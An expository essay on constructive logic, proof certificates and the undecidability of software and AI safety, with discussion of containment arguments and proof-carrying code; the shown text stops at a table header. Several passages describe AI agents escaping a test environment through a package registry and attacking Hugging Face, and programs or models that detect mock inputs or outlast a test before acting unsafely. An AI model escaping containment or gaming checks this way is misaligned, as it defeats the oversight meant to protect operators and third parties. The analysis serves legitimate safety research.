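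Miquel calls the general result a "realizability collapse". A translated formula is always Harrop, and it has a realizer exactly when the original is true in the classical sense. So checking whether a given dummy realizes a given formula can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary statement of arithmetic is true. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has, defines arithmetical truth, so no level of the sequence Π1, Π2, Π3, … contains the whole realizability relation.

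### Kreisel's second clause

In 1962, Kreisel proposed a repair for the same gap in the informal constructions of Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov. He required a proof of "if A, then B" to be a pair ⟨*q*, *f*⟩, where *f* is a method that turns proofs of A into proofs of B and *q* is a proof that *f* does this. Logicians call the requirement to include *q* the second clause, and Kreisel also added it for "not" and "for every".

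The other connectives don't need a separate proof. As *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) explains, a construction for "A and B" consists of a construction for A and one for B, and if each comes with a proof of its own correctness, the pair needs no further proof. Only a general method, which has to work on inputs nobody has seen yet, needs a separate one. *A joint logic of problems and propositions* (2025) calls this requirement the Proclus–Kreisel principle, because the Greek philosopher Proclus stressed it for geometry long before Kreisel. A solution to a construction problem in Euclid first gives the lines and circles to draw, then proves that the resulting figure has the required property.

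*Kreisel's Theory of Constructions, the Kreisel-Goodman Paradox, and the Second Clause* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2016) traces Kreisel's reasons for requiring an attached proof to an objection that Gödel raised in a 1933 lecture. On the constructive reading, a proof of "if A, then B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Gödel argued that the totality of all proofs is vague because no procedure generates it. The reading may also be circular. Kreisel later observed that a natural proof of A sometimes uses a proof of "if A, then B", so the proofs of A that the method must handle may include some that contain the method itself.

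Kreisel also wanted the relation "*p* is a proof of A" to be decidable, because "we recognize a proof of an assertion when we see one". The second clause lets one recognize a proof of an implication by inspecting *q* instead of surveying all proofs of the premise. Kreisel's formal theory has one basic relation, "*q* proves that *s*(*x*) is true for every *x*", which he assumed to be decidable. He then used it to define what counts as a proof of a compound formula, in a way that keeps this decidable too.

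Under the second clause, the developer of the file manager hands over the program and a proof that it answers every request with a permitted action. The evaluator can use the program to manage files and the proof to decide whether to trust the program. For the claim "no input ever causes a violation", the developer hands over the constant program and a proof, and the evaluator can discard the program.

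### Why many logicians rejected it

Early surveys of constructive logic included the second clause, but by the mid-1980s most logicians had dropped it. The abbreviation "BHK", which they still use for the constructive reading, reflects this change. According to Dean and Kurokawa, Troelstra originally used the K for Kreisel, but it now stands for Kolmogorov. The philosopher Michael Dummett wrote in 1977 that the theory Kreisel had built around the idea was of the greatest importance, but in the second edition of the same book, published in 2000, he wrote that it had not proved fruitful.

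Dag Prawitz objected that the clause leads to an infinite regress. If understanding a proof *p*₁ of A requires a proof *p*₂ that *p*₁ is a proof of A, then *p*₂ seems to require a *p*₃, and so on. Jean-Yves Girard thought the clause settled nothing and had no mathematical content. Michael Beeson worried that it makes the explanation of proof circular, since one can no longer explain proofs of complicated statements through proofs of simpler ones. He also worried that it treats "*p* is a proof of A" as a mathematical statement on the same level as A.

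Per Martin-Löf avoided this last step. In his type theory, an ancestor of Rocq and Lean, "*p* has type A" is a judgment about the system and not a formula in it, so nobody can ask for a proof of it inside the system. According to *A joint logic of problems and propositions*, Martin-Löf stressed that the Proclus–Kreisel principle fails there.

These objections are about what "if, then" means, and an evaluator can mostly set them aside. When *q* is a formal proof, the regress stops after one step, because a finite computation can check that *q* is a proof. Girard's complaint is also weaker, since for a Harrop claim *q* is the only part of the pair with any content. But the evaluator must still trust the checker and its rules of proof.

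### The Kreisel–Goodman paradox

A further reason for the theory's decline was a contradiction that Nicolas Goodman, who developed Kreisel's theory further, published around 1970. It affects a simple version of the theory with these features:

- **Reflection.** If *p* proves A, then A is true.
- **Decidability.** For any *p* and A, either *p* proves A or it doesn't.
- **Internalization.** Whenever one can derive a statement in the theory, some construction in the theory proves it.
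- **Self-reference.** The theory contains a programming language without types, in which every operation *f* on programs has a fixed point, a program *d* equivalent to *f*(*d*).

Let *f* turn any statement into the statement that nothing proves it. The fixed point of *f* is a statement D that is equivalent to "nothing proves D".

1. Suppose that some construction *p* proves D. By reflection, D is true.
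2. So nothing proves D, and in particular *p* doesn't. This contradicts the assumption.
3. By decidability, *p* either proves D or doesn't, so it doesn't. Since *p* could have been any construction, nothing proves D.
4. That is equivalent to D, so steps 1 to 3 amount to a derivation of D.
5. By internalization, some construction *c* proves D.
6. By step 3, *c* doesn't prove D.

Scott Weinstein blamed the paradox on the second clause because it requires proofs about proofs. Dean and Kurokawa disagree, and the derivation supports them. None of its six steps depends on Kreisel's reading of "if, then", and the theory allows the same derivation even if nobody uses the theory to interpret logic. Proofs about proofs also don't cause inconsistency by themselves, since ordinary arithmetic has them and is consistent.

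Kreisel's formulations restrict the programming language so that nobody can construct D. Goodman kept the language and sorted constructions into levels. One can then prove that nothing at level *n* proves that level's version of D, but this proof belongs to level *n* + 1, so no contradiction follows. Goodman proved the resulting theory consistent, but it needs many new axioms, some of which lack a clear justification in the constructive reading. Beeson gave up decidability but kept the second clause, which is odd because decidability was the reason for adding that clause.

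Dean and Kurokawa would rather limit internalization. They rebuild the argument in a logic in which *c* is a detailed record of steps 1 to 4. That record must include a single proof that reflection holds for all constructions. They doubt that anyone is entitled to such a proof without an independent account of what all the constructions are. Gödel made a similar complaint in 1933.

A consistent formal system such as Peano arithmetic has decidable proofs, self-referential sentences and a form of internalization, so it can avoid the paradox only by restricting reflection. For each particular number, it can prove that if the number encodes a proof of A, then A, but it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This limit is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An evaluator who fixes a formal system in advance and checks proofs in it therefore avoids the paradox.

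### Checking a program by running it on a mock

Given a fixed formal system, one can also define the evidence for a formula as a formal proof of it. Barenbaum calls this the "formalist escape route". It makes evidence checkable, but the formulas then have no meaning apart from the system's rules, so the rules look arbitrary and nobody can ask whether they are sound. Barenbaum's alternative, epistemic realizability, stays closer to Kleene. A realizer is still a program that behaves in the right way, but another program can now recognize it as a realizer.

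Each formula A gets two programs, a verifier and a generator. The verifier takes a candidate and signals success if the candidate is a realizer of A. The generator is a mock witness, which behaves like a realizer of A in general without being any particular one. Software engineers similarly test a payment program against a fake bank.

The definitions for "if A, then B" depend on each other:

- To verify a candidate M for "if A, then B", run M on the mock for A and give the result to the verifier of B.
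- The mock for "if A, then B" is a program that takes any input, runs the verifier of A on it and, if that succeeds, returns the mock for B.

For a basic formula *a*, which has no parts, the mock is a token that only the verifier of *a* accepts. Suppose a program takes two inputs and returns the first, and the verifier checks whether it realizes "if *a*, then if *b*, then *a*". The verifier gives the program a token for *a* and a token for *b*. The program returns the token for *a*, so the check succeeds. A program that returned the token for *b* would fail.

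Kleene's clause requires a realizer of an implication to work on every realizer of the premise. A single trial is enough to check this because the candidate can't open the envelopes or make new ones. It can only pass them along or run a mock function on something, in which case the mock checks what it receives. Barenbaum proves a property called universality, which takes the place of Kleene's "for every": if a program succeeds on the mock for A, it also succeeds on everything that the verifier of A accepts.

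The candidate must also be pure, meaning that its text contains no mocks or verifiers. Otherwise it could return the envelope that the verifier was waiting for. A pure program has no envelope to return, so it can't realize a basic formula on its own. This also shows that the logic doesn't prove everything.

Barenbaum proves soundness and completeness for each of three logics. Soundness means that if the logic proves a formula, the program corresponding to the proof passes the verifier. Completeness means that if a pure candidate passes and its own computation can be run to an end, its fully simplified form corresponds to a proof of the formula.

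| Logic | What it can express | Corresponding programming language |
|---|---|---|
| minimal logic | "if, then" only | simply typed lambda calculus |
| second-order intuitionistic logic | also "for every proposition" | System F |
| higher-order intuitionistic logic | also "for every predicate", and so on upward | System Fω |

To verify a claim about every proposition, the verifier invents a fresh name and checks the claim for that name. Second-order logic can also encode numbers, and a single test on a mock number can replace an enormous computation. Barenbaum considers the program that takes *n* and returns 2ⁿ. One short calculation on a mock number confirms that the program turns every number into a number, while confirming directly that its output on 1000 is a number would take more steps than any computer could perform.

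Soundness and completeness together imply that a formula has a realizer of this kind exactly when it has a proof. Kleene's realizability also gives realizers to some unprovable formulas, such as Gödel's sentence G. Any form of evidence that a machine can recognize must either be missing for some true Π1 claims or exist for some false ones. If a program can recognize evidence, another program can list every claim that has evidence, by trying all candidates on all claims. But no program can list exactly the true Π1 claims, because the list would include every true claim that a program never stops, and could be used to solve the halting problem.

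Barenbaum's verifiers are also only semi-decidable. They succeed on every realizer in finite time but may run forever on a bad candidate, whereas a conventional proof checker can always reject a bad proof. The method handles "or" only through an encoding in second-order logic, and its extension to classical logic is still in progress. It is unclear how to extend the method to dependent elimination, the rule Lean and Rocq use to prove by induction that something holds for every number or list. Proofs about real software use this rule constantly.

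Barenbaum suggests that programmers could write verifiers in an ordinary language such as Python and check programs by running them, without reading their source code. This works only if the programs have no side effects and can't tell mock inputs from real ones. A program that can tell them apart could pass the check and then behave differently on real inputs. Nothing prevents a language model from doing this, since it can read everything in its input.

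## Which safety properties have finite witnesses

The logical form of a safety claim determines what a proof of it must contain. Many properties that people require of software belong to one of six kinds, each with its own usual witness.

| Property | Logical form | Witness | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| this output obeys a rule | decidable | the output itself | runs the rule's test |
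| some run breaks the rule | Σ1 | the violating run | replays it |
| a bad event never happens | Π1 | an inductive invariant | checks the start, one general step and the absence of the bad event |
| every request is eventually served | Π2 | a ranking function | checks that a whole number falls at every step |
| no secret influences the output | Π1 or Π2, depending on what an observer can see | a relational invariant | compares two copies of the system, one step at a time |
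| the chance of failure is at most *p* | Π1 | a supermartingale certificate | checks that an average never rises |

To check the first two properties, the evaluator only has to run something. The other four cover infinitely many cases, so their witnesses are parts of a proof. These witnesses can be checked because their conditions concern a single state or a single step rather than a whole run.

In program verification, "safety property" refers only to the third kind. A fire alarm that never rings satisfies the safety property "the alarm never rings without a fire". A useful alarm must also ring when there is a fire, which is a property of the fourth kind.

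### An invariant with numbers

Suppose a system stores two whole numbers, *x* and *y*. It starts at (1, 1), and each step replaces (*x*, *y*) with (*x* + *y*, *y*). The claim is that *x* ≥ 1 always holds. This is true because the system goes through (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on.

A proof by induction has to show that the property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The second part fails because the state (1, −5) satisfies *x* ≥ 1, but the next state, (−4, −5), doesn't. The system never reaches (1, −5), but the proof can't use this fact because its only assumption about the current state is that *x* ≥ 1.

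The remedy is to prove more. Take the condition "*x* ≥ 1 and *y* ≥ 0":

1. It holds at the start, because 1 ≥ 1 and 1 ≥ 0.
2. Every step preserves it. If *x* ≥ 1 and *y* ≥ 0, then *x* + *y* ≥ 1, and *y* doesn't change.
3. It excludes the bad event, because any state that satisfies it has *x* ≥ 1.

A condition that passes these three checks is an inductive invariant. It proves the claim for every number of steps without the need to run the system. It also allows states that the system never reaches, such as (7, 40), but the proof is still valid.

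Bradley's *Understanding IC3* calls a state like (1, −5) a counterexample to induction. Such a state shows that the proof needs another fact, not that the property is false. Sometimes one can prove the missing facts one at a time, as here, where *y* ≥ 0 is inductive by itself. This doesn't work in one of Bradley's examples, where the system again starts at (1, 1) but each step replaces both numbers with their sum. The claim is that *y* ≥ 1. Neither *x* ≥ 0 nor *y* ≥ 1 is inductive alone, as the states (0, −5) and (−1, 1) show, but the two together are.

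Bradley's algorithm IC3 automates the search for invariants. It keeps a series of conditions, where condition number *i* holds in every state the system can reach within *i* steps. If condition *i* is the latest and allows a state one step away from a violation, the algorithm tries to prove that state unreachable within *i* steps and strengthens the conditions accordingly. As *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the search ends when it finds a real violation or when two neighboring conditions become identical. In the second case, that condition is an inductive invariant. Either result gives the evaluator a certificate, but on a system with infinitely many states the search may never end.

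That paper and *CIll* (2026) add language models to the search. *CIll* uses counterexamples to induction to guide the model's suggestions. A wrong suggestion only wastes time, because the three checks will reject it.

How hard the three conditions are to check depends on the arithmetic they use. In the example with *x* and *y*, they use only addition and comparison, and Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide every such statement about whole numbers. If statements can also multiply variables together, no program can decide all of them, so the developer may have to supply a proof of the conditions along with the invariant.

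In principle, every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely "the system can reach this state". The first two checks are then trivial, but the third becomes "no reachable state is bad", which is the original claim. An invariant is useful only if it describes the states more simply.

### Witnesses for service, secrecy and chance

A ranking function assigns a whole number to each state, and the number falls at every step until the promised event happens. Since the number can't fall below zero, the event must happen eventually. Suppose a program serves one request per step from the front of a queue, and new requests join at the back. The ranking function for each request is the number of requests ahead of it. Here it also gives a deadline, because a request with 12 ahead of it is served at step 13. If urgent requests may jump the queue, the number can rise, and an ordinary request may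 wait forever.

Checking secrecy requires comparing two runs, because a single run doesn't show what would have happened with a different secret. A relational invariant is a condition on two copies of the system that receive the same public inputs but hold different secrets. Suppose a payroll program stores a secret salary and publishes a counter that goes up by 1 at each step. The relational invariant is "both copies have the same counter". It holds at the start, and adding 1 to both counters preserves it. If the program instead added 2 whenever the salary was above 50,000, the step would break the invariant, and anyone watching the counter could learn whether the salary was above 50,000.

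The payroll example assumes that the copies move in step. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies an observer who sees everything a program publishes but not when. If one copy has published a 0 and the other nothing, the program may be leaking its secret, or the second copy may just be slow. Secrecy against this observer is Π2-complete, meaning it has the form Π2 and is as hard as any question of that form. Pérez-Acle proves the same for "every request eventually gets an answer", and proves that safety properties are only Π1-complete. Someone who watches an unsafe program will therefore eventually see a violation, but some leaks and some unanswered requests have no finite witness.

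To see how this affects testing, Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. A test that compared what the two copies had published after 1,024 steps wrongly rejected 918 programs that leak nothing. Both copies of each of these programs publish the same endless sequence, but at different speeds. Longer tests don't remove this kind of error. A relational invariant for such a program has to match the two copies by what they have published, not by how many steps they have taken.

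The witness that a system fails with probability at most *p* is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to each state. V must be at most *p* at the start and at least 1 in every failure state, and its expected value after a step must never exceed its current value. This last property makes V a supermartingale. If the system failed with probability greater than *p*, the failures alone would push the expected value of V above *p*, which is impossible because that expected value starts at or below *p* and never rises.

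As an example, take an archive with 10 copies of a file. Each day it loses a copy with probability 1/3 and gains one with probability 2/3, and it fails if no copies are left. Let V be 1/2ⁿ when there are *n* copies, so V is 1 at failure. The expected value after one day is

1/3 × 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2/3 × 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ = 1/2ⁿ,

the same as before. The chance that the archive ever loses its last copy is therefore at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. No simulation could establish this for all future days, though the certificate does depend on the figure of 1/3 being right.

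### Why a failed search settles nothing

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, use these logical forms to compare two events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI released its collection of AI-written mathematics. Kang and Kim argue that both events involved the same kind of system, in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a mechanical check keeps those that work. The July candidates were exploits, which the agents ran against their target, and the October candidates were proofs, many of which Lean checked.

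A mathematician wants to establish that a proof exists, which is a Σ1 claim, so one successful candidate is enough. Someone defending a computer system wants to establish that no exploit exists, which is a Π1 claim, and an attacker needs only one exploit to refute it. A failed search for a proof wastes some computing time, but after a failed search for exploits, the defender may go on relying on a system that isn't safe. OpenAI, for example, had tested and validated its test environment before July, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

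Kang and Kim generalize the earlier halting argument about the valve to show that no program can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. In their version, when the simulation ends, the new program behaves like Q, which can be any program that breaks the rule, instead of opening a valve.

The argument requires that at least one program break the rule, since otherwise every program is safe and there is nothing to decide. It also requires that the simulation neither break the rule nor stop Q from breaking it later. A rule against taking more than ten steps doesn't meet this second condition, because a long simulation would already break it.

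Kang and Kim prove that no AI can get around this, even one trained on every exploit anyone has ever found. Suppose a model proposes candidate attacks on each program, a checker tries them, and the system reports "no exploit" after a number of failures that can depend on the program. Any exploit the system reports is real, because the checker has run it, but the system also reports "no exploit" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

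The system must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could list them in a table and correct those answers, and the corrected system would decide safety for all programs, which is impossible. This argument holds however the model chooses its candidates, as long as it is a program that always produces the next one. Better training changes the order in which candidates arrive, so the system finds more exploits within its budget, but an answer of "no exploit" is still inconclusive. Without a limit on the number of attempts, the system would never finish on a safe program.

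The same result applies to the search for proofs, including proofs of safety. If an AI system fails to prove that a program is safe, the program may be unsafe, the next candidate may be a valid proof, or the program may be safe but not provably so in the chosen theory.

Even if infinitely many unsafe programs pass a test, they may be rare. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. A search that finds no violation can therefore be good evidence that a program is safe if nobody designed the program to pass. It is much weaker evidence if the program's author knew how long the test would last, because a program can pass a 128-step test by counting to 129 before it does anything unsafe.

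### A proof for one program

None of this prevents us from proving that a particular program is safe, as the invariant does for the system with *x* and *y*. It only rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, including programs written to defeat it. Similarly, mathematicians can prove theorems of arithmetic even though no procedure can decide which statements are theorems.

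Some safe programs can't be certified, at least for a time. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote. The test ran it for a million steps and found nothing wrong. A similar program could look for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could have certified that program either before the Lean proof of the hypothesis, and its certificate would now have to include that proof. A developer could avoid the need for such proofs by deleting the instruction that opens the safe.

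That remedy works more generally. One can add a filter to any program to recognize and block the forbidden action. The filtered program is easy to prove safe because the proof only has to cover the filter. If the original program was safe, the filter never blocks anything, and the two programs behave identically except for speed. So although undecidability prevents some safe programs from being certified, a certifiable program can do whatever they do. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing a system together with its proof instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterward.

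The filter has to see every action before it takes effect. Kang and Kim point out that such a monitor replaces a Π1 claim about the program with another Π1 claim, that nothing bypasses the monitor. The agents in July got out through the package registry, which fetched software and was the only component of the environment with internet access.

There is no such remedy for "every request eventually gets an answer". A time limit guarantees an answer but may cut off a correct one that needed longer. No fixed theory that proves only true claims can certify every behavior with this property. Suppose we list all the programs that such a theory proves will answer every request with a number. We can then write a program that, on request *n*, runs the *n*th program on the list on request *n* and adds 1 to its answer. The new program always answers, but its answer to request *n* differs from the *n*th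 program's. So the theory can't certify any program that behaves the same way.

### Containment and restricted systems

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) makes the best-known argument that AI safety is undecidable. It defines containment as a strategy that stops a program from running on an input if this would harm humans, and allows it otherwise. The input can be the whole state of the world. The paper shows that no procedure can decide in general whether running a program will harm anyone. The proof uses the same reduction from the halting problem, with an explicitly harmful operation in place of the valve.

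The theorem is correct, but it concerns arbitrary programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which regards powerful AI systems as uncontainable, notes this limitation. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other machine. Formal verification can handle restricted classes of programs, but they consider such programs useless for society's hardest problems, because a machine would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input to solve them.

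This doesn't follow. Many programs written in general languages have easy safety proofs, and the one with *x* and *y* would be a few lines of Python. Even a program that can simulate every machine can have such a proof if it can reach the outside world only through a suitable filter. The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires the strategy to allow every harmless run. A gatekeeper that rejects every doubtful program doesn't need to solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle makes this precise by showing that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden one. The list can omit any other harmless programs. The Linux kernel already works this way when it loads small extension programs. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe, and rejects some safe ones. Computability theory doesn't tell us how much useful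 work a superintelligence could do in practice under such restrictions.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that developers should build AI systems from components already proved to have the desired property, using operations that preserve it, and should guarantee that every system halts. Their main example is a neural network of fixed size, which always halts. If its input has L bits, one can test the output for all 2ᴸ inputs, so whether the network has the property is decidable, though nobody could finish the computation for realistic inputs. They prefer to add a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable dummy output. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable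 but doesn't guarantee it, and warn that a language model that halts on every call can become an agent that never halts if somebody runs it in a loop.

But the question in the neural network example is decidable more because the number of inputs is finite than because the network is guaranteed to halt. Pérez-Acle has a counterexample showing that guaranteed halting is not enough when there are infinitely many inputs. For any machine, there is a program that, on input *n*, runs the machine for *n* steps and returns 1 if it has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it always returns 0 exactly when the machine never halts, and no procedure can decide that for every machine.

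Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could check all their states. A complete check would be a proof, as Kang and Kim note, but *n* bits of memory allow 2ⁿ states. Pérez-Acle shows that there is no general shortcut. If a checker must decide whether a program breaks the rule within T steps, one can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker can answer correctly only by using roughly all T steps. In an experiment with eight checkers, only the one that simulated all T steps was never wrong about a program written against it. A faster checker must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer, and a certificate checker is allowed to decline.

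Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues against Melo and colleagues that an AI system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might run on. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that any one finite structure can be checked. The theorem also does not rule out proofs of particular statements about all finite structures, such as an invariant that covers queues of every length.

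Gumbau Mezquita shows that in general no algorithm can decide whether a system's modification of itself will preserve a safety property. The paper's conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing is too strong. Suppose version *t* of a system answers every question with the number 2*t*, and then replaces itself with version *t* + 1. Its behavior never stops changing, but a one-line induction proves that every version always answers. The induction still works if the replacement rule is dangerous for other systems, for example because it replaces any system that answers with an odd number with one that never answers.

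### Does complexity put safe behavior out of reach?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues for a different kind of limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan encodes an input, an AI system's output and a policy as a single string *x*, and writes P(*x*) for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem is that a sound formal theory whose proofs a program can list cannot prove any statement of the form "P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*" once *n* is large enough.

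The proof comes from Gregory Chaitin's work in the 1970s. Suppose the theory did prove such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all the theory's proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print the *x* in it. This program has to contain the theory's rules and the number 1,000,000, which together might take 10,000 bits. A program of 10,000 bits would then print *x*, which contradicts the theory's proof that printing *x* takes more than a million bits.

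The theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. The theory can't prove the second half of the statement, K(*x*) > *n*, and it couldn't do so even if there were no policy. An evaluator only needs the first half, that *x* complies with the policy.

Suppose a policy forbids vehicle speed commands above 30 km/h, the input is a camera image of random noise, and the output is 0. The input and output together may have a complexity of many millions of bits, but proving that they comply only requires comparing 0 with 30. In general, if a program can test for compliance, any theory with basic arithmetic can prove every true instance by recording the run of that test. Hasan's conclusion is therefore false for all such policies.

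The conclusion is true for some policies that no program can test, but complexity is not the reason. Only finitely many strings have a complexity of *n* or less, so a verifier that certified every compliant interaction above the bound would miss at most finitely many. Adding those in a finite table would let it certify every compliant interaction, which is impossible for a Π1-complete policy, for example. Hasan's own proposal, to attach a proof of P(*x*) to each interaction, makes sense only if P(*x*) is provable for complex *x* too.

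Pérez-Acle has a sound result that involves the size of the checker. For any checker that certifies only safe programs, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe, and the checker would have certified an unsafe program. So no such certificate exists, and the program searches forever, which makes it safe even though the checker can't certify it. The program is longer than the checker by only a fixed amount. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was 938 to 949 characters. The loss is small, because the program never does anything visible and could be replaced by one that does nothing, which is easy to certify.

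### Where risk remains after a proof

Suppose a developer does supply a proof that a program is safe, and the checker accepts it. Kang and Kim identify four places where the risk can still lie:

1. **The checker.** It must accept only genuine proofs.
2. **The theory.** The axioms and rules behind the proof must be consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.
3. **The definitions.** The formal rule must express what people mean by "safe".
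4. **The match with the deployed system.** The real system must not be able to do anything that the mathematical model of it can't.

A proof of a Π1 claim can be trusted as long as the theory is consistent. If the theory proved "this program never breaks the rule" and the program did break it, the theory could also prove the violation by recording the run where it happened, and so would contradict itself. Consistency isn't enough for the Π2 claim that every request is eventually served, because a consistent theory can prove that a program will stop when it actually runs forever, and no finite part of the run will expose the mistake.

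A proof of safety replaces one Π1 claim with two others, "the checker accepts only genuine proofs" and "the theory is consistent." Kang and Kim still think this is a good exchange, because everyone who uses the same checker and theory relies on the same two claims, and logicians have studied the consistency of such theories for a century. People must also judge whether the definitions are right and whether the formal model matches the deployed system. Mathematicians also depend on a checker, a theory and definitions, but they have no deployed system to match. The tests of the July environment covered the package registry only as a way to fetch software, but it could also be made to send requests to other servers. A safety proof that modeled the registry the same way would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

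## Forms of certificate for an output, a program or a computation

Invariants and ranking functions prove properties of every run of a system. A user may only need to know that one answer is right, which is often much easier to prove. Computer scientists have designed certificates for single answers, for whole programs and for computations that someone else ran.

### One answer at a time

Suppose we want to split five tasks, A to E, between two machines, but some pairs can't share a machine: A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E, and E and A. An ordinary program for this problem returns yes or no, and the user can't tell whether a bug has affected the answer. A certifying algorithm returns a witness along with each answer. Mathematicians call the task problem deciding whether a graph is bipartite. It is the first example worked through in *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues,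 2010).

Their algorithm puts A on machine 1. B and E conflict with A, so they go on machine 2. C conflicts with B and D conflicts with E, so both go on machine 1. But C and D also conflict. The algorithm then traces the conflicts that determined their placement, from C to B to A and from D to E to A. Together with the conflict between C and D, these form a cycle through A, B, C, D, E and back to A. Tasks around the cycle would have to alternate between the two machines, which is impossible with an odd number of tasks. The algorithm therefore returns the answer no, with the cycle as the witness.

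If C and D could share a machine, the algorithm would end with A, C and D on machine 1 and B and E on machine 2. The answer would then be yes, and this split would be the witness.

The checker is simple in both cases. For a split, it confirms that the two tasks in each conflict are on different machines. For a cycle, it confirms that the listed conflicts are real, that they form a closed loop and that there are an odd number of them. The user only has to see that this particular cycle rules out a split. The theorem that every graph without a valid split contains an odd cycle explains why the algorithm always finds a witness, but the user doesn't need to know it.

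The algorithm realizes the claim "every graph has a valid split or an odd cycle", and both alternatives have witnesses that a program can check. The more obvious wording, "has a valid split or doesn't", is also true of every graph, but a realizer of "doesn't" carries no information.

A witness predicate is a test W(*x*, *y*, *w*) on an input *x*, an output *y* and a witness *w*. If the test succeeds, then *y* is a correct output for *x*. McConnell and colleagues also require that the test be easy to carry out and that it be easy to see why success implies correctness. They don't define "easy" exactly, but their requirements rule out two useless witness predicates. In one, *w* is a complete record of the program's run. Anyone can replay the record, but they would have to prove the program correct to know that it ends in the right answer. The other ignores *w* and tests directly whether *y*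 is correct, which may be as hard as the original problem.

Some certificates depend on an assumption about the input. Binary search, for example, looks up a number in a sorted list by starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. If the number is missing, the witness is a pair of neighboring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. If the program searches for 5 in the unsorted list 2, 8, 5, it looks at 8, goes left, finds 2 and stops. It answers that 5 is not in the list, with 2 and 8 as the witness. The checker accepts because 2 and 8 are neighbors and 5 lies between them, even though 5 is in the list. The witness proves only that either the list isn't sorted or the number isn't in it. To rule out the first possibility, the program would have to read the whole list, and the search would no longer be fast.

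A certificate of this kind covers only one input. The program may return a wrong answer on the next, although the checker will reject it. The certificate also doesn't show which program produced the answer. A developer could say that an approved model found the split when a different model did, and the checker would accept the split because it is valid whichever model found it. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to run the tasks, but it does to an evaluator who wants to learn about the model.

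McConnell and colleagues prove that anyone with a formal proof that a deterministic program is correct on all inputs can make the program certifying while slowing it by at most a constant factor. The witness consists of the program's text, the correctness proof and a record of the run. The checker verifies the proof and replays the run. McConnell and colleagues concede that this is not practical, since people mostly want certifying algorithms when they have no such proof. Someone who has a proof can check it once and then run the program without checking each output.

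### A program with its proof attached

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used such proofs to let an operating system run machine code from people it has no reason to trust. They called the method proof-carrying code. (The "kernel" in their title is the core of an operating system, not of a proof assistant.)

The operating system's designer first publishes a safety policy with three parts. The precondition describes the machine's state when the foreign code starts. A set of axioms and rules determines what counts as a proof. The last part is a program that reads machine code and produces a formula, the verification condition. If this formula is provable, the code never breaks the policy.

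One of their examples is a table in which each user has an entry made up of a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag is not 0. Slightly simplified, the code is as follows:

1. Read the tag.
2. Read the data and add 1.
3. If the tag is 0, go to step 5.
4. Write the new data back.
5. Stop.

The generator works backward from the end. Step 5 requires nothing, and step 4 requires the data to be writable. Step 3 weakens this to "if the tag is not 0, the data is writable", because the program skips step 4 otherwise. Steps 2 and 1 add that the data and the tag are readable. All of this follows from the precondition, so a proof is easy to find. If the programmer had left out step 3, the condition would require the data to be writable whatever the tag is. This doesn't follow from the precondition, so there would be no proof to attach.

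The programmer sends the code and the proof together. The operating system recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the proof proves it. If somebody alters the code on the way, the verification condition usually changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the altered code still passes, it is still safe. By contrast, a digital signature only shows who sent the code, and trusted people can sign unsafe programs by mistake.

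Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in a typed language, so their proof checker is a type-checker, written in about five pages of C. They tested the method on four packet filters, small programs that examine each message arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy lets a filter read the message and 16 bytes of working memory, but write only to the working memory. It also allows only forward jumps, which guarantees that the filter stops.

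| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
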